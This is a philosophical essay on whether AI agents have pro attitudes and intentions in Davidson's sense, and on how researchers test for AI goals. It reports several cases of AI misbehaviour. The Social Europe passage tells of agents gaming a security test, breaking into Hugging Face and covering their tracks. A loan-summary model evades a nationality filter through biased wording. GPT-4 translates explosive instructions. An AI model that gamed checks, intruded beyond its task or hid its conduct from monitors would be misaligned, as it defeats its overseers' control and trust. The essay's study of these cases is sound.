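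A better approach is to vary the supposed cause and see whether the action varies with it. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes such a test for both people and AI systems. A mental state is a *difference-making* cause of an action if the agent would not have performed the action without the state, and would still have performed it with the state in other, similar circumstances. Suppose that Mira's customers are American and she wants the month first. If the agent then leaves the line alone, but changes it in the original case however she words her request, its goal seems to make a difference. We could test the belief similarly, by giving the agent evidence that the fault is somewhere else.

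List's test may also help settle a question Davidson left open, whether a man's wish to lose weight makes him exercise *because* it is a wish to lose weight. On List's view, the wish is the right cause to mention if the exercise depends on the wish and not on exactly which neurons realise it. Similarly, the agent's goal is the right cause to mention if the change to the code depends on the goal and not on the precise numbers inside the computer.

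Even if a system passed these tests, a state that matched its behavior could cause that behavior without making it intentional. For example, the agent's notes about the faulty line might fill the disk and corrupt that line in a way that happened to correct it. But this is the problem of Davidson's nervous climber, and it is no worse for computers than for people.

### Instruction, reward, disposition or character

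These tests don't identify what in the agent would be the pro attitude. Some earlier AI systems had parts named after attitudes, as in *belief-desire-intention* software, which explicitly builds on our everyday psychological concepts. In a simple planning program, the model of the surroundings can count as the beliefs, the goals as the desires and the intermediate steps as the intentions. But a programmer could have given the list of desires any other name without changing what the program did, so the name is not evidence that the program has pro attitudes. These programs also fit Davidson's suspicion that the programmer has supplied the meaning.

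Mira's instruction to correct the form isn't itself a pro attitude. Like the custom of tipping, an instruction can move someone to act only if they favour following it. Suppose her agent reads the sentence "Email the customer list to this address" in a file and carries on correcting the form. It has followed one instruction and not the other, and we need something in the agent to explain why.

Another candidate is the reward that developers use in training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually have people or other AI systems rate its responses, then adjust it to produce more responses like the highly rated ones. One common way to do this is *reinforcement learning*, which makes a system more likely to repeat behavior that earned reward.

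Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, defends the common practice of calling reinforcement learners "agents" but not systems that learn by *supervised learning*, which are trained to match correct answers, such as labels for photographs. Both kinds of system learn to respond selectively to their inputs, which is enough for agency on the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria. But Butlin thinks only reinforcement learning is sensitive to the *instrumental* value of a response. It produces systems that use the effects of their earlier outputs on their later inputs to do well over a whole series of interactions. This wouldn't help a program that labels photographs, since its answer about one photograph doesn't affect which one comes next.

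In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin adds that it is reasonable to say some reinforcement learners act for reasons. These systems use a model of their surroundings to search ahead, as a chess program does when it works out where a move would lead. This resembles Davidson's pair of attitudes because the system must both evaluate results and predict what will bring them about.

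A reinforcement learner doesn't necessarily want the reward it is trained on. A man may have become honest because he was praised for honesty as a boy, but he can return a lost wallet without wanting praise. A system could come to represent its own evaluation and try to do well on it, but then that aim would be the pro attitude, and the reward would help explain how the system acquired it.

The best candidates therefore seem to be dispositions produced by training. Mira's agent seems generally disposed to do what its user asks, and it has learned from her message what she wants. We might say that it favours doing what she asks and believes that changing the line is a way to do so. A human employee could have this reason, or could care about giving customers the right date, or both.

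The radio man also had a disposition, but it gave no hint of anything good about turning on radios. Mira's agent can at least write that customers will turn up on the wrong day. If it means what it writes, it has something like the evaluation of the action that Davidson describes. But on his view, whether it means anything depends on its history.

Some people would say that these goals belong only to a character. A model trained on the writing of many people can imitate many of them, and developers train it to keep mostly to one role. Longreads' *What Is Claude?* (2026) quotes a description of Claude, a model made by Anthropic, as like a contractor who builds what clients want, within limits. Perhaps the model doesn't have the contractor's wants, just as an actor playing Macbeth doesn't want the Scottish throne.

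But we say this about the actor because his other wants, such as to play the part well and catch the last train home, explain what he does. Suppose a man spent his whole life playing a baker and really baked bread every morning. It would be odd to deny that he wanted the bread to rise. If the helpful character's goals explain the changes to Mira's files, and no further goals lie behind them, calling the character a role makes little difference to C1 and C2.

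### Whose attitude it would be

The same language model may be working for Mira and for a rival bakery at the same moment, and each bakery may want to appear above the other in search results. If the model had all the goals it was serving, it would want each bakery to be above the other. It seems better to attribute Mira's goal to the whole system working for her, which includes the model and its instructions, notes and tools. List similarly attributes free will to an AI system as a whole rather than to the computer that runs it, just as we say that a person chooses rather than her brain.

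On this view, the character is a way the system behaves, not a separate owner of the goal. The general disposition to be helpful comes from the model, so many systems share it, as many people might share a strict upbringing.

One odd consequence is that the owner of a pro attitude might exist for only twenty minutes. Davidson can allow this, since a pro attitude can be as brief as an urge to touch somebody's elbow. He also thought that nobody can have just one desire, and a new system meets this condition because it starts with whatever dispositions and information the model acquired in training.

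### A party in Smallville

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that most theories of belief and desire imply that language agents have both. They rely mainly on an experiment by Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2023), who populated a simulated town called Smallville with language agents. Each agent began with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. It recorded its observations in ordinary sentences, used a language model to judge which mattered, drew general conclusions from them and wrote a plan for each day. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited residents, asked what activities they would like and used their answers to plan the party.

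Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply one theory after another to agents of this kind:

| Theory | What it requires | Does the party planner qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositions without experience (Stalnaker, Marcus) | A suitable pattern of action and reasoning | Yes |
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that makes sense as rational, given the beliefs and desires | Yes |
| Dispositions with experience (Schwitzgebel, on belief) | Also dispositions to have certain experiences | A borderline case if it has no experiences |
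| Hedonic theory of desire | A disposition to feel pleasure when the thing seems to be so | No, if it has no experiences |
| Representationalism (Fodor) | Inner states that have content, cause behaviour and largely follow everyday psychology | Yes |
| Functionalism based on everyday psychology (Lewis) | States that play the roles that everyday psychology describes | Yes |
| Functionalism based on the science of the human mind | States that play the roles that this science describes in people | Perhaps not |

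Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini defend their answer about representationalism by pointing to the sentences in the agent's memory. The sentence about the party has content, since it is in English, and it affects what the agent does. Some philosophers think that humans think in an inner language, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that these agents' language of thought is English. The sentence must also play the right role. If the agent had stored it and never used it in planning, it would have been no more a desire than an item on the programmer's list of "vegetables".

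Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's treatment of interpretationism is less convincing when applied to Davidson, whom they name as one of its main defenders. They are right that it would be hard to explain the agent's many conversations without mentioning the party, but Davidson also required a suitable history and a shared world. All the information the Smallville agents had about the town came from written descriptions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that some interpretationists add background conditions, and Davidson is best read as one of them.

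The case for attributing pro attitudes to Mira's agent is stronger, since the order form is real and she can check it herself. On Davidson's account, it seems that such an agent may have pro attitudes about forms and files, though his vagueness about history makes it hard to be confident, and the case for pro attitudes about bread is weaker.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about chatbots without this sort of added structure. They find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but think it is an open question whether the models' behaviour is stable enough to show goals. They consider the models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. This is compatible with the verdict on Smallville, because the party planner has a written goal and a memory that help keep its behaviour steady.

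### Explanations we can't do without

List's argument is different and doesn't begin from any particular theory of desire. Dennett sometimes treated the success of the intentional stance as what makes something an agent. List treats it only as evidence of agency, much as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists. He thinks the evidence is especially good when we can't adequately explain the thing in any other way.

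A complete record of the calculations inside Mira's computer might show how each character of the new code was produced. But it would be hard to see from the record that the agent was looking for a fault, or that it would have changed a different line if the fault had been there. List points out that software engineers face a similar problem with ordinary programs. They know that a computer is a physical device, but they still need a description of what its software is doing.

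An observer who doesn't know how Davidson's missile works has no better explanation of its behavior than one that mentions beliefs and desires, although the missile has neither. Someone who knew that it steers toward heat could explain its behavior just as well without them. The missile therefore need not be a counterexample to List's argument, but that argument is strong only if we would still need to mention an AI system's goals when we understood its mechanism well.

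A sceptic might reply that the model just produces whatever a helpful programmer would have written in the circumstances. The beliefs and desires in the explanation would then belong to an imaginary programmer. We might predict much of what Mira's agent does this way. But to get the details right, we would have to suppose that the imaginary programmer had read exactly the files the agent had read, and misread any it had misread. If the imaginary programmer's beliefs have to change whenever the agent finds something out, it is hard to see what we gain by attributing them to someone imaginary rather than to the agent.

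### Different answers to different prompts

List discusses the objection that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users, or to the same question in different words. On this view, a model is a "stochastic parrot", which produces text that fits statistically with what came before. Its answers may then not come from any stable state that could be a belief or a pro attitude.

List replies, following Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, that accurate beliefs might be very useful for predicting text, so training may produce them even though it doesn't aim at them. Whether it has is largely an empirical question. He mentions a study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023), who found parts of language models that reliably encode where places are and when things happened, regardless of the prompt's wording. But this is better evidence of stable beliefs than of stable wants, since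 a model could represent such facts accurately without having settled preferences.

If pro attitudes belong to the whole system working for a particular user, differences between users matter less. Two lawyers from the same law school may argue opposite sides of a case without either being inconsistent. A single agent that keeps changing its aims for no reason while it works is more worrying.

Shea, in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that some theories of agency overlook the need for unity of purpose. For Dennett, having goals means displaying a certain pattern of behaviour, so a system can't have goals unless its behaviour is fairly coherent. But if goals are real internal representations, a system could have several and pursue them in ways that undermine one another. Someone at a buffet may want both to eat a lot and to keep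 his friends' good opinion. To achieve either, he needs a fairly stable way of weighing one against the other, and can't put back a cake to impress his friends and then take three more.

Shea concludes that realists about agency should also ask how well a system's goals fit together. He treats this coherence as a matter of degree, since people are often incoherent too. He thinks the need for coherence grows as systems get better at pursuing goals.

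Suppose Mira also asked her agent to keep the site fast. The agent adds a check that catches wrong dates, removes the check because it slows the page, then adds it again. Each step may have a primary reason that satisfies C1 and C2. But if this went on all afternoon, we would begin to doubt that the agent had a settled attitude toward either speed or correct dates. C1 and C2 concern one action at a time, so we need Davidson's wider theory to explain this doubt. On that theory, we can attribute attitudes only as parts of a largely rational pattern.

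### Goals that come from someone else

Another common objection is that AI systems only ever serve other people's goals. A 2026 article in Social Europe argues for this by discussing an incident earlier that year in which, by its count, around 1,200 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where AI developers share their work. The agents were supposed to be solving test problems in computer security. About a third of the problems were impossible to solve as instructed, but the agents worked out how the test generated its answers. They wrongly assumed that a scorer would look at how they had reached their solutions and mark them down for cheating, so they broke into Hugging Face to find out how the scorer worked and to cover up what they had done.

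The author defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and thinks the incident shows that even very sophisticated AI systems lack it. The author argues that agents with their own goals would have questioned an absurd assignment, or tried to escape in order to be free. People sometimes carry out absurd orders too, but the author replies that they can refuse, and that they have to overcome their own judgment or discomfort to obey, while an AI system has nothing to overcome.

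Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, agree that people mostly set the goals of current AI systems, leaving the systems to choose subsidiary goals and plans. They point out that people and animals also revise their ultimate goals. But Chai and Railton don't think an agent's goals must originate in the agent itself, and they describe independence as one of many dimensions of agency.

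Davidson's account does not require agents to originate their goals, since neither C1 nor C2 restricts where a pro attitude comes from. His list of pro attitudes includes social conventions and economic prejudices, which people mostly get from others. People also don't choose to be hungry. If Mira had asked her nephew to correct the form, the idea would have been hers, but he would still have had a reason for changing the code.

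Davidson said that the engineers' wants explain the missile's movements better than any wants of its own. That explanation worked because the engineers wanted to destroy aircraft, and the missile was doing what they had designed it to do. It doesn't support the objection here, because presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face or believed in the scorer the agents were worried about. People had set the original task, but to explain the break-in we have to mention a belief and a subsidiary goal that no person had.

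This might be compatible with the article's view, since the article stresses that such systems can have unintended effects. The article could still maintain that the agents' *ultimate* goals were borrowed. That seems true, but it is a point about the agents' independence. The fact that they didn't try to escape also doesn't show that they were just tools, since something can have goals without wanting freedom.

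A few of the agents refused to take part, calling the attack unethical. The author dismisses this as statistical variation because the same models joined in on other occasions. That may be right, but the variation alone is not enough support, since people also refuse on some occasions and not others. We need to know whether the agents that refused did so because they noticed that the attack was outside the task.

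The people who make and operate an AI system can be responsible for what it does even if it has pro attitudes. Similarly, a parent can be responsible for what a small child does with a box of matches, even though the child wanted to light one. One motive for denying that AI systems have goals is to keep responsibility with their makers and operators, but that doesn't require the denial.

### Not caring who wins

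Someone might grant all this and still say that an AI system doesn't *care* whether it succeeds. The abstract of a talk called *Desire homuncularism* develops this thought from Dennett's late suggestion, made in 2017, that a genuine mind must have parts that themselves have simpler forms of caring and agency. The abstract gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go extremely well but doesn't seem to care about winning. Language models may be similar. They may have rich representations of the world but be, in the philosopher Keith Frankish's phrase, "conatively bankrupt".

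The abstract compares corporations with volunteer clubs. A corporation still aims at profit after replacing an employee, but a club's aims may change when it gains a member, because they come from what its members want. This is also supposed to make a club's goals harder to fake. Someone might satisfy a corporation's goal by altering numbers in a spreadsheet, but would have to deceive every member to satisfy a club's goals this way. On this view, a mind's goals are made up of the goals of its parts.

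Davidson's conditions don't require an agent to care about the outcome, if caring means feeling something about it. The worry about fake success is more relevant to his account. Suppose Mira's agent could make the test order show the right date without correcting the form, and treated that as an equal success. We should then say that it favoured actions that make the test come out right, and had no attitude toward the form itself. This would change the property F in its primary reason, but the agent would still have a primary reason. Similarly, a student who copies her friend's essay to get good marks still wants something, even if she has no interest in history.

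It is less clear why the parts of an agent must have goals of their own. Having such parts may be how living things come to have desires that are firmly connected to the world, and it may matter a great deal for whether we should be concerned about an AI system's welfare. But Davidson's conditions concern how an agent's attitudes combine to produce its actions, not whether its parts want anything.

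Davidson's remarks about chess suggest a more modest version of the objection. Ordinary desires give way to others and fade when nothing comes of them. Mira's agent might meet the first condition by refusing to correct the form if doing so would require exposing her customers' card numbers. It is less clear that failure ever makes it lose interest in the form, rather than try another method or run out of time. A want that never faded would be unusual, though a lifelong devotion to honesty may not fade either, and Davidson counted that as a pro attitude.

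## How goals and intentions are tested for in AI systems

An AI agent that runs every test twice before changing a file may care a great deal about avoiding faults, or it may care only moderately but think that faults are likely. An observer can't tell which from the choice alone, because the choice depends on both what the agent wants and what it believes. Davidson met the same problem with people in the 1950s, before he wrote about reasons and causes.

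### One choice and two unknowns

Suppose Sam takes an umbrella on a walk. He gives a value of 10 to a dry walk with nothing to carry and 8 to a walk with an umbrella, whatever the weather. Here are two of the many explanations of his choice:

| | Chance of rain, in Sam's view | Value of getting wet | Expected value of leaving the umbrella | Value of taking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam doesn't much mind getting wet | 0.3 | 0 | (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × 0) = 7 | 8 |
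| Sam hates getting wet | 0.1 | −20 | (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × −20) = 7 | 8 |

He takes the umbrella in both cases, and by the same margin. We can't tell from his choice alone how likely he thinks rain is or how much he minds getting wet, but if we knew one, we could work out something about the other.

At Harvard in 1949, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee tried to measure how much people value money by offering them bets. They told people the odds and assumed that people believed those odds. In *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (1955), Davidson, Siegel and Suppes objected that this assumption was no better supported than assuming that twice the money is worth twice as much to people, which would let one use the same choices to measure belief instead. They also objected that nearly every choice was between betting and not betting, so anyone who enjoyed gambling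 for its own sake would distort the results.

### A die marked ZOJ and ZEJ

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way around the problem in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". Davidson rediscovered Ramsey's method at Stanford, and recalled that Patrick Suppes saw its potential before he did.

The first step is to find an event, E, that the person treats as equally likely to happen or not, without asking her about probabilities. She is offered a choice between two bets. One pays her 13 cents if E happens and costs her 7 cents if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse. If she thought E more likely than not, she would prefer the first bet, and if she thought it less likely, the second. If she is indifferent, and stays indifferent whatever the two amounts are, she must think E is as likely as not. She must also not care about E for its own sake, since a supporter of the home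 team might prefer to bet on her team even if she thought the teams evenly matched.

Even a coin may not work, since some people favour heads, so Davidson and his colleagues used a die with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three.

With such an event, one can compare differences in value. Let V(x) be the value a person gives to outcome x. Suppose she is indifferent between a bet that gives her x if E happens and y if it doesn't, and a bet that gives her u if E happens and v if it doesn't. Then:

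½V(x) + ½V(y) = ½V(u) + ½V(v)

*Notes to Frank Ramsey* (MacBride and Marion, 2019) shows that the halves cancel, and the equation becomes V(x) − V(u) = V(v) − V(y). So moving from u to x is worth as much to her as moving from y to v.

Davidson and colleagues gave losing 4 cents a value of −1 and winning 6 cents a value of 1. These values are arbitrary, like the numbers given to the freezing and boiling points on a thermometer. They then looked for the loss that would make a person indifferent between losing 4 cents for certain and taking a bet that would either win her 6 cents or lose her that amount. Since the certain loss has a value of −1, the two outcomes of the bet must average −1, so the larger loss must have a value of −3. For someone who valued money strictly in proportion to its amount, this loss would be 14 cents. Someone who is indifferent at 11 cents gives more weight to each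 cent as her losses grow.

Repeating this gave six amounts of money with values of −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5. Four indifferences are enough to find the four new amounts. The theory then predicts nine more indifferences, and because any of these predictions could turn out to be false, the experiment could show that the numbers measured something.

Finally, the values give a way to measure belief. Suppose someone is indifferent between losing 4 cents for certain, which has a value of −1, and a bet on some other event, which has a value of 5 if the event happens and −3 if it doesn't. If p is her degree of belief that the event will happen, then 5p − 3(1 − p) = −1, so p is ¼.

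According to Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, nineteen male students took part in the experiment in spring 1954. In their 1955 report, Davidson, Suppes and Siegel concluded only that one can measure utility in this way for *some* people, in suitable circumstances. They published the results as a book, *Decision Making: An Experimental Approach*, in 1957. *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility* (Davidson and Suppes, 1956) sets out axioms that allow utility and belief to be measured separately.

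In a less successful second experiment in 1955, Davidson and Suppes offered seven music students bets with classical LP records as prizes. Moscati reports that the students often preferred one record to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. This made it hard even to rank the records, let alone measure how much more a student wanted one than another. The records were probably too similar for the students to have settled preferences among them.

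Ramsey's method bears on C1, the condition that an agent has a suitable pro attitude and belief, because it separates the attitude from the belief. But it doesn't test C2, the condition that they cause the action. Even if a student's choices fitted the numbers perfectly, that would show only that he chose *as if* he were weighing values and probabilities.

Davidson later noticed a third unknown, which is what the person takes the words to mean. In these experiments a person is actually choosing between descriptions of bets, and the experimenter assumes that they both understand the descriptions the same way. Davidson thought experiments had repeatedly cast doubt on this assumption. He therefore proposed to start from something simpler, a person's preference that one sentence rather than another be true, and to work out her beliefs, desires and meanings together. Researchers who study language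 models also usually work with preferences between sentences, but they tend to take the meanings for granted.

### Would the agent still act?

A different kind of test asks what an action was *for*. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, start from the idea that someone who waters her plants to make them grow would not bother if they were going to grow anyway. They propose roughly this definition:

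- **Intention:** An agent intends to cause outcome *o* by doing *a* if some alternative action would have been at least as good, by the agent's own lights, had it been guaranteed to cause *o* too.

In Davidson's example, a man turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Suppose he values having the light on at 10 and the effort of flipping the switch at -1. He doesn't know about the prowler, so alerting the prowler adds nothing to the value he expects from flipping the switch.

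| What is assured in any case | Value of flipping | Value of not flipping | Would he still flip the switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 0 | Yes |
| The light comes on | 9 | 10 | No |
| The prowler becomes alert | 9 | 0 | Yes |

Under this definition, the man who flips the switch intends to turn on the light but not to alert the prowler. The definition also correctly implies that an electrician who flips a switch to test the circuit does not intend to light the room, because she would still need to flip it if someone assured her that the room would be bright anyway.

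People often have more than one reason for an action. Ward and colleagues allow for this by looking for the smallest *set* of outcomes that, if guaranteed whatever the agent did, would make an alternative at least as good. The agent intends every outcome in that set. Suppose the man knows about the prowler and would quite like to scare him off, which is worth 2 to him, so flipping the switch is now worth 11. Staying put would be worth 10 if only the light were guaranteed and 2 if only the scare were, so he would flip the switch in either case. If both were guaranteed, staying put would be worth 12, so he intends both. If scaring the prowler were worth only ½, the light would be enough by itself, and scaring him would be a welcome side effect. That seems about right, though it is a little odd that a small change in how much he wants something can turn it from a side effect into an aim.

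The definition concerns outcomes and C1 concerns kinds of action, so to apply the definition to the man who promised to help his neighbour move, we have to count his own helping as part of the outcome. The definition also doesn't help with the nervous climber, because it starts from a decision and he never made one.

The full definition depends on how the agent itself sees the situation, which is hard to find out for an AI system. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which we bring about the outcome ourselves and see whether the agent acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always does what is best for it, however we change the situation, and departs from its usual behaviour only for something strictly better.

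They apply the behavioural version to agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. In the standard game the coin is always at the far right. When researchers put it directly in front of an agent trained on that game, the agent carried on to the right as before, so it apparently hadn't been going there to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its course. (Checking every combination of outcomes is impractical, so strictly the test shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason for the first agent.)

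Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They asked it whether someone who might be having a heart attack should chew aspirin, and it answered that the person should call for emergency help and not treat themselves. When the question added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They also instructed it to get the user to say "banana". It gave hints about yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned a banana, and continued when the user mentioned an apple.

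This is better evidence for C2 than a record of what an agent usually does. If the hints stop once the user has said "banana", they seem to depend on whether the user has said it. List proposes varying the supposed cause to see whether the action varies, for the same reason. But the examples are only demonstrations, and Ward and colleagues warn that a language model's responses can depend on small details of wording.

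A thermostat also passes the test. If the room is already warm, it leaves the boiler off, so by the behavioural definition it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, but say it is more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent. It seems best to use the test to find out which goal a system has when we already have grounds for thinking it has goals.

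Ward and colleagues' most revealing example is one in which their test goes wrong. They asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, without naming the explosive, and the model did so. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had been translating in order to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped when that outcome was assured. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The model may not have identified the instructions as being for C-4 until the user mentioned it, in which case the added sentence changed a belief. Or it may have known all along, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm, which would be a change in the strength of a pro attitude.

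### Scoring a mouse

Other researchers try to measure how strongly goal-directed a system is. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott and colleagues score a system by how well they can predict its behaviour if they assume it pursues a given *utility function*, a rule that assigns a value to each outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard explain in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that the score is lowest when a system acts at random and highest when it always takes a uniquely best action.

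Suppose a mouse in a maze comes to many forks, with cheese down one branch each time, and takes that branch nine times out of ten. Someone who thinks it is after cheese, but makes mistakes, can give that branch a probability of 0.9. Someone with no idea what it is after can only give each branch 0.5. We can measure the advantage of the first prediction with logarithms to base 2:

0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.53

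A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 1, and one that did so half the time would score 0.

This measure quantifies how well Dennett's intentional stance predicts behavior, and a heat-seeking missile could get a high score. It offers some support for C1 if we already think the mouse has beliefs and desires, but it can't show that a desire for cheese caused the mouse to turn left.

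Rajcic and Søgaard object that the measure confuses having a goal with being able to reach it. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse looking for cheese and a mouse wandering about may behave the same way. They also imagine a mouse that "collects" a black hole. The mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it goes, so its behavior could not show whether it wanted to.

MacDermott and colleagues' measure scores a system zero when it can't affect the outcome. This seems the right score for the system's behaviour, but it doesn't follow that the system wants nothing. People have wishes about the past, for example, which nobody could discover by watching what they try to do.

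A model that does a task badly may lack the skill, or it may not be using the skill it has. To tell these apart, Tom Everitt and colleagues measure the skills separately in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), much as Ramsey fixed belief before measuring desire. In one kind of task, a model has to build a tall tower from blocks whose heights it can find out only by taking unreliable measurements. The researchers test how well the model can measure and compare blocks. They then calculate how tall a tower it could build if it fully used these abilities, and compare that with the tower it builds. Suppose random choices would give a tower of 8 centimetres and full use of its abilities would give 20. A model that builds a tower of 17 centimetres has gone three quarters of the way from random choice to full use of its abilities.

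"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" (Everitt et al., 2025) measures goal-directedness by how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal it has been given. It reports tests of models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, most of which did not make full use of their abilities. Encouraging a model to try harder made only a moderate difference. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something about the model and not just about each task.

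This method separates the parts of C1 better than MacDermott's, since a poor result need not count against the pro attitude if the model lacked the skill. But the researchers supply the goal in the instructions, so they measure how far a model pursues a goal it is given, not what it would pursue otherwise, and they don't test C2.

### Cheese, or any cheese?

Rajcic and Søgaard object more generally that the same behaviour fits many slightly different goals. If the mouse reaches the cheese, it may have wanted that piece, any cheese, or something to stop it being hungry, and it may have wanted to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Each further detail we add gives another goal that fits the behaviour. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A score only measures how well a system fits a formal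 model that the researcher chose.

A record of past behaviour is consistent with many goals, but a further experiment can often distinguish them. Suppose a mouse is heading for a piece of cheese. If we swap the cheese for another piece and the mouse carries on, it didn't want the first piece in particular. If we offer it nuts and it loses interest in the cheese, it was probably just hungry. The observer chooses which of these tests to run, but not how the mouse responds.

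Sometimes no experiment will give an answer, because the mouse has no disposition either way. Similarly, a person who wants a biscuit may have no view about whether it should be round, so the want itself is unspecific. Davidson also accepted that different assignments of belief and desire could account for the same facts equally well, and thought this no more troubling than being able to give a weight in grams or ounces. The comparison works only for assignments that predict the same behaviour in every situation, and wanting this cheese predicts different behaviour from wanting any cheese in some situations.

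Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that goals are harder to measure when agents respond to each other. If two mice are competing for cheese and one turns away from it, that mouse may be bad at following a scent, or it may be bluffing. To decide which, the other mouse has to consider what the first expects it to think, and so on. MacDermott's measure assumes that nothing in an agent's surroundings makes decisions in this way, and methods that allow for other agents quickly become too slow to compute. This is a serious practical problem for measuring the goals of AI systems that deal with people, but as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge, failing to measure a goal doesn't show that the system lacks it.

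### Asking a model what it prefers

The studies discussed so far look at what systems do in a task. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues instead asked language models which of two states of the world they would prefer. They used 500 descriptions of outcomes, presented each pair in both orders, and repeated each question many times. They then looked for values that would explain the answers, allowing for some random variation.

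Their statistical method comes from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who noticed in the 1920s that people asked repeatedly to compare the same two lights don't always call the same one brighter. Mosteller and Nogee also used this idea, counting someone as indifferent to a bet if he accepted it half the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models gave more consistent answers. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A less than 1 per cent of the time, and in this respect did better than Davidson's music students. The value these models gave to a lottery also came closer to the probability-weighted average value of its prizes. Some of the apparent preferences were disturbing. Answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it valued lives in some countries much more than lives in others.

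The consistency is evidence that such answers are not just noise. But Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that answers of this general kind are fragile. They studied tests that use survey questions to identify a model's cultural values, and found that changing the format of the questions could change the results considerably. Asking every question in the same words could therefore produce answers that are consistent with one another but differ from those the model would give to other wordings. Forcing a model to choose can also make a slight leaning look like a considered view.

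Another difficulty is that people usually value an outcome partly for what they expect it to lead to. Suppose a model "prefers" that a hospital receive a million pounds rather than a museum. It may value health more than art, or it may expect the museum to waste the money. The numbers fitted to its answers combine its values with its expectations. Davidson and his colleagues used small sums of money, which their students actually won or lost, to minimise such complications. Moscati describes how the economists Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman criticised Thurstone in 1942 for asking about imaginary goods, because they thought a satisfactory experiment needs actual reactions to actual stimuli. It is unclear what would be equivalent to real money for a language model.

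This kind of study therefore bears mainly on prediction, mostly of answers to similar questions. A model's answers would be better evidence for the pro attitude in C1 if they also matched what it did when it had files to change or money to spend. They don't bear on C2, because an answer can fit a set of values that played no part in producing it.

### Looking for goals inside

If a pro attitude is an inner state, it might be possible to find it by looking inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss an attempt by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, who trained a program to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether the model had been trained with sparse or dense feedback. Sparse feedback is like giving a mouse cheese only at the end of a maze, while dense feedback is like telling it at every step whether it is getting warmer. Xu and Rivera took the activity associated with sparse feedback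 as a sign of goal-directedness. But their program might only be detecting traces of the training, and even a reliable sign that a system has *some* goal wouldn't show what the goal is. Mazeika and colleagues also trained probes that could predict, from a large model's internal activity, the value its answers would imply for an outcome.

A probe shows that information is present, but not that the system uses it. Testing C2 requires changing the internal state and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Ulisse Mini and colleagues did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), using a network that guides a simulated mouse to cheese. They found eleven places in the network that track where the cheese is. By altering the activity there, they could sometimes send the mouse to a part of the maze that had no cheese.

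This is much better evidence that an inner state causes the behaviour, but it is less clear whether that state is more like a belief or a pro attitude. If the altered activity represents the cheese as being in the top corner, the researchers have given the mouse something like a false belief, and it goes to the corner because it still wants cheese. To change the pro attitude, they would have to leave the network's representation of the cheese's location alone and make the mouse want something else. These two changes are not easy to tell apart, even with access to every number in the network.

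### Beliefs that change with the question

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) reach a similar conclusion about deception in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They want examples of AI systems deceiving people to achieve something, which researchers could use to test detectors. But labelling an example requires knowing what the system believes and is trying to do. They argue that this is difficult at best, and that there may sometimes be no fact of the matter about what current language models believe or are trying to do.

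An AI system's behaviour can be compared to that of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs to relieve itself, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to think it needs to relieve itself, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining in the same way when the owner is clearly sceptical, the second, simpler explanation looks better.

One AI example is a model trained to summarise loan applications. The training favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a second program penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the second program didn't catch. It might have been choosing its words to hide what it was doing, or it might just have picked up a habit of describing some applicants more harshly. In Davidson's terms, the model had a primary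 reason for hiding something only if the first explanation is right.

Smith and colleagues recommend putting a model in slightly different situations and comparing what it does. This is the right sort of test for both C1 and C2, but they point out that a new prompt can also change what the model believes. If a model says opposite things in two conversations, it may not be lying in either, because the second prompt may have persuaded it. Similarly, a model told to act as a dishonest salesman may say false things because it is following instructions, not because it wants anyone to believe what it says.

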